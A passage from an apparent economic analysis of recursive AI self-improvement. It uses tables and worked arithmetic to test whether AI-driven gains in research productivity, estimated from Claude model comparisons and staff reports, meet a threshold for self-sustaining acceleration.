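The next table combines these effects into rough weights for the period after full automation. It weights AI labour at 0.33 and experiments at 0.67, uses the conversion of 1 to 2 from the ECI calculation, and keeps σ at 1. Each entry is the percentage rise in research input from a 1% gain.

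| Gain | Experiments stay the same size | Experiments grow with the largest runs |
|---|---|---|
| Faster inference only | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Better learning method, same running cost | 1.0 to 1.3 | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| Faster code for training, inference and experiments | 1.3 to 1.7 | 0.67 to 1.0 |

Speedups that apply everywhere have the largest weights because they add copies as well as improving training. With the earlier example's returns of 0.83 for learning methods and 0.24 for throughput, the weighted sum in the first column is between 1.15 and 1.50. Without throughput it would be 0.83 to 1.10, so leaving out the speedups could change whether the sum exceeds 1. In the second column the sum is 0.43 to 0.80 with throughput included, so the size of useful experiments matters more than the choice of efficiency series.

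Neither specification shows which column is right. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive and adds that nobody knows whether the need for experimental compute rises with training compute.

### The bar for acceleration today

Full automation is still some way off, so *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also tests whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain acceleration without further growth in people or chips. Its condition is

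r × (research effort gained per ECI point) × 6.5 > 1

The paper sets r at 1, so the threshold is 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort per point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by about 15%.

The paper estimates the actual gain by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 points lower. Studies at that time had not established that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is roughly 4. The paper concludes that AI progress has not reached the threshold, though the gain per point appears to be rising.

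This conclusion depends on how fast efficiency is assumed to grow. The third column of the table keeps the paper's 6.5 and changes only r, with research input still tripling each year. These bars are calculated from published inputs, but nobody has published them as estimates.

| Efficiency growth per year | r | Bar with 6.5 held fixed | Bar with 6.5 recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 0.83 | 18% | 17% |
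| 3× | 1.00 | 15% | 15% |
| 6× | 1.63 | 9.4% | 12% |
| 10× | 2.10 | 7.3% | 11% |

Once efficiency grows by about 7× a year, the bar falls below the inferred 9% and the verdict changes, so growth of 10× a year is more than enough. If efficiency otherwise tripled each year, adding throughput growth of 1.3× a year would lower the bar from 15% to about 12%, which isn't enough to change the verdict. If efficiency otherwise grew 6× a year, the same addition would lower the bar to about 8%, which is enough.

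But the third column probably exaggerates the effect of faster efficiency growth. Many estimates of efficiency growth are residuals, so for a given record of capability, a higher estimate implies that each doubling of effective compute adds less capability, and the figure of 6.5 should fall. The last column corrects for this by assuming that training compute grows 4.5× a year and holding total capability growth at the level implied by the paper's own inputs. If efficiency grows 10× a year, the figure falls to 4.4 and the bar is 11%, so the conclusion doesn't change. The third column would still be right if the higher rate reflected faster growth in capability.

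The inferred 9% is even less certain than the bar. The paper considers the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate. If the true gain were twofold, the top of the range in METR's survey of technical workers, the gain per point would be about 4%, and r would have to be about 3.6 to reverse the conclusion. The staff were also describing their own work, while research effort includes compute. If labour had a third of the weight, even a fourfold gain would raise research effort by only about 3% a point. The fourfold figure also refers to Mythos Preview, while the 16 points refer to Opus 4.8, so the two may not cover the same increase in capability.

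The paper's formula for AI labour gives another reason to doubt the 9%. It calculates the research effort gained per point as γ multiplied by AI labour's share of research spending. With γ between 0.15 and 0.3, a 9% gain would require a share of 29% to 58%, but the share is probably still small, according to the paper. Reaching the 15% bar would require a share of at least 51%, and if γ is 0.15, even a share of 100% would fall just short.

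An average since February 2025 can still hide a recent rise. If one of the two doublings in a fourfold gain had come from the last four points, each of those points would have added about 19%. That would exceed the 15% threshold, but weighting it by labour's one-third share of research would reduce it to about 6%. Chan and colleagues accept the paper's conclusion for now but think gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.
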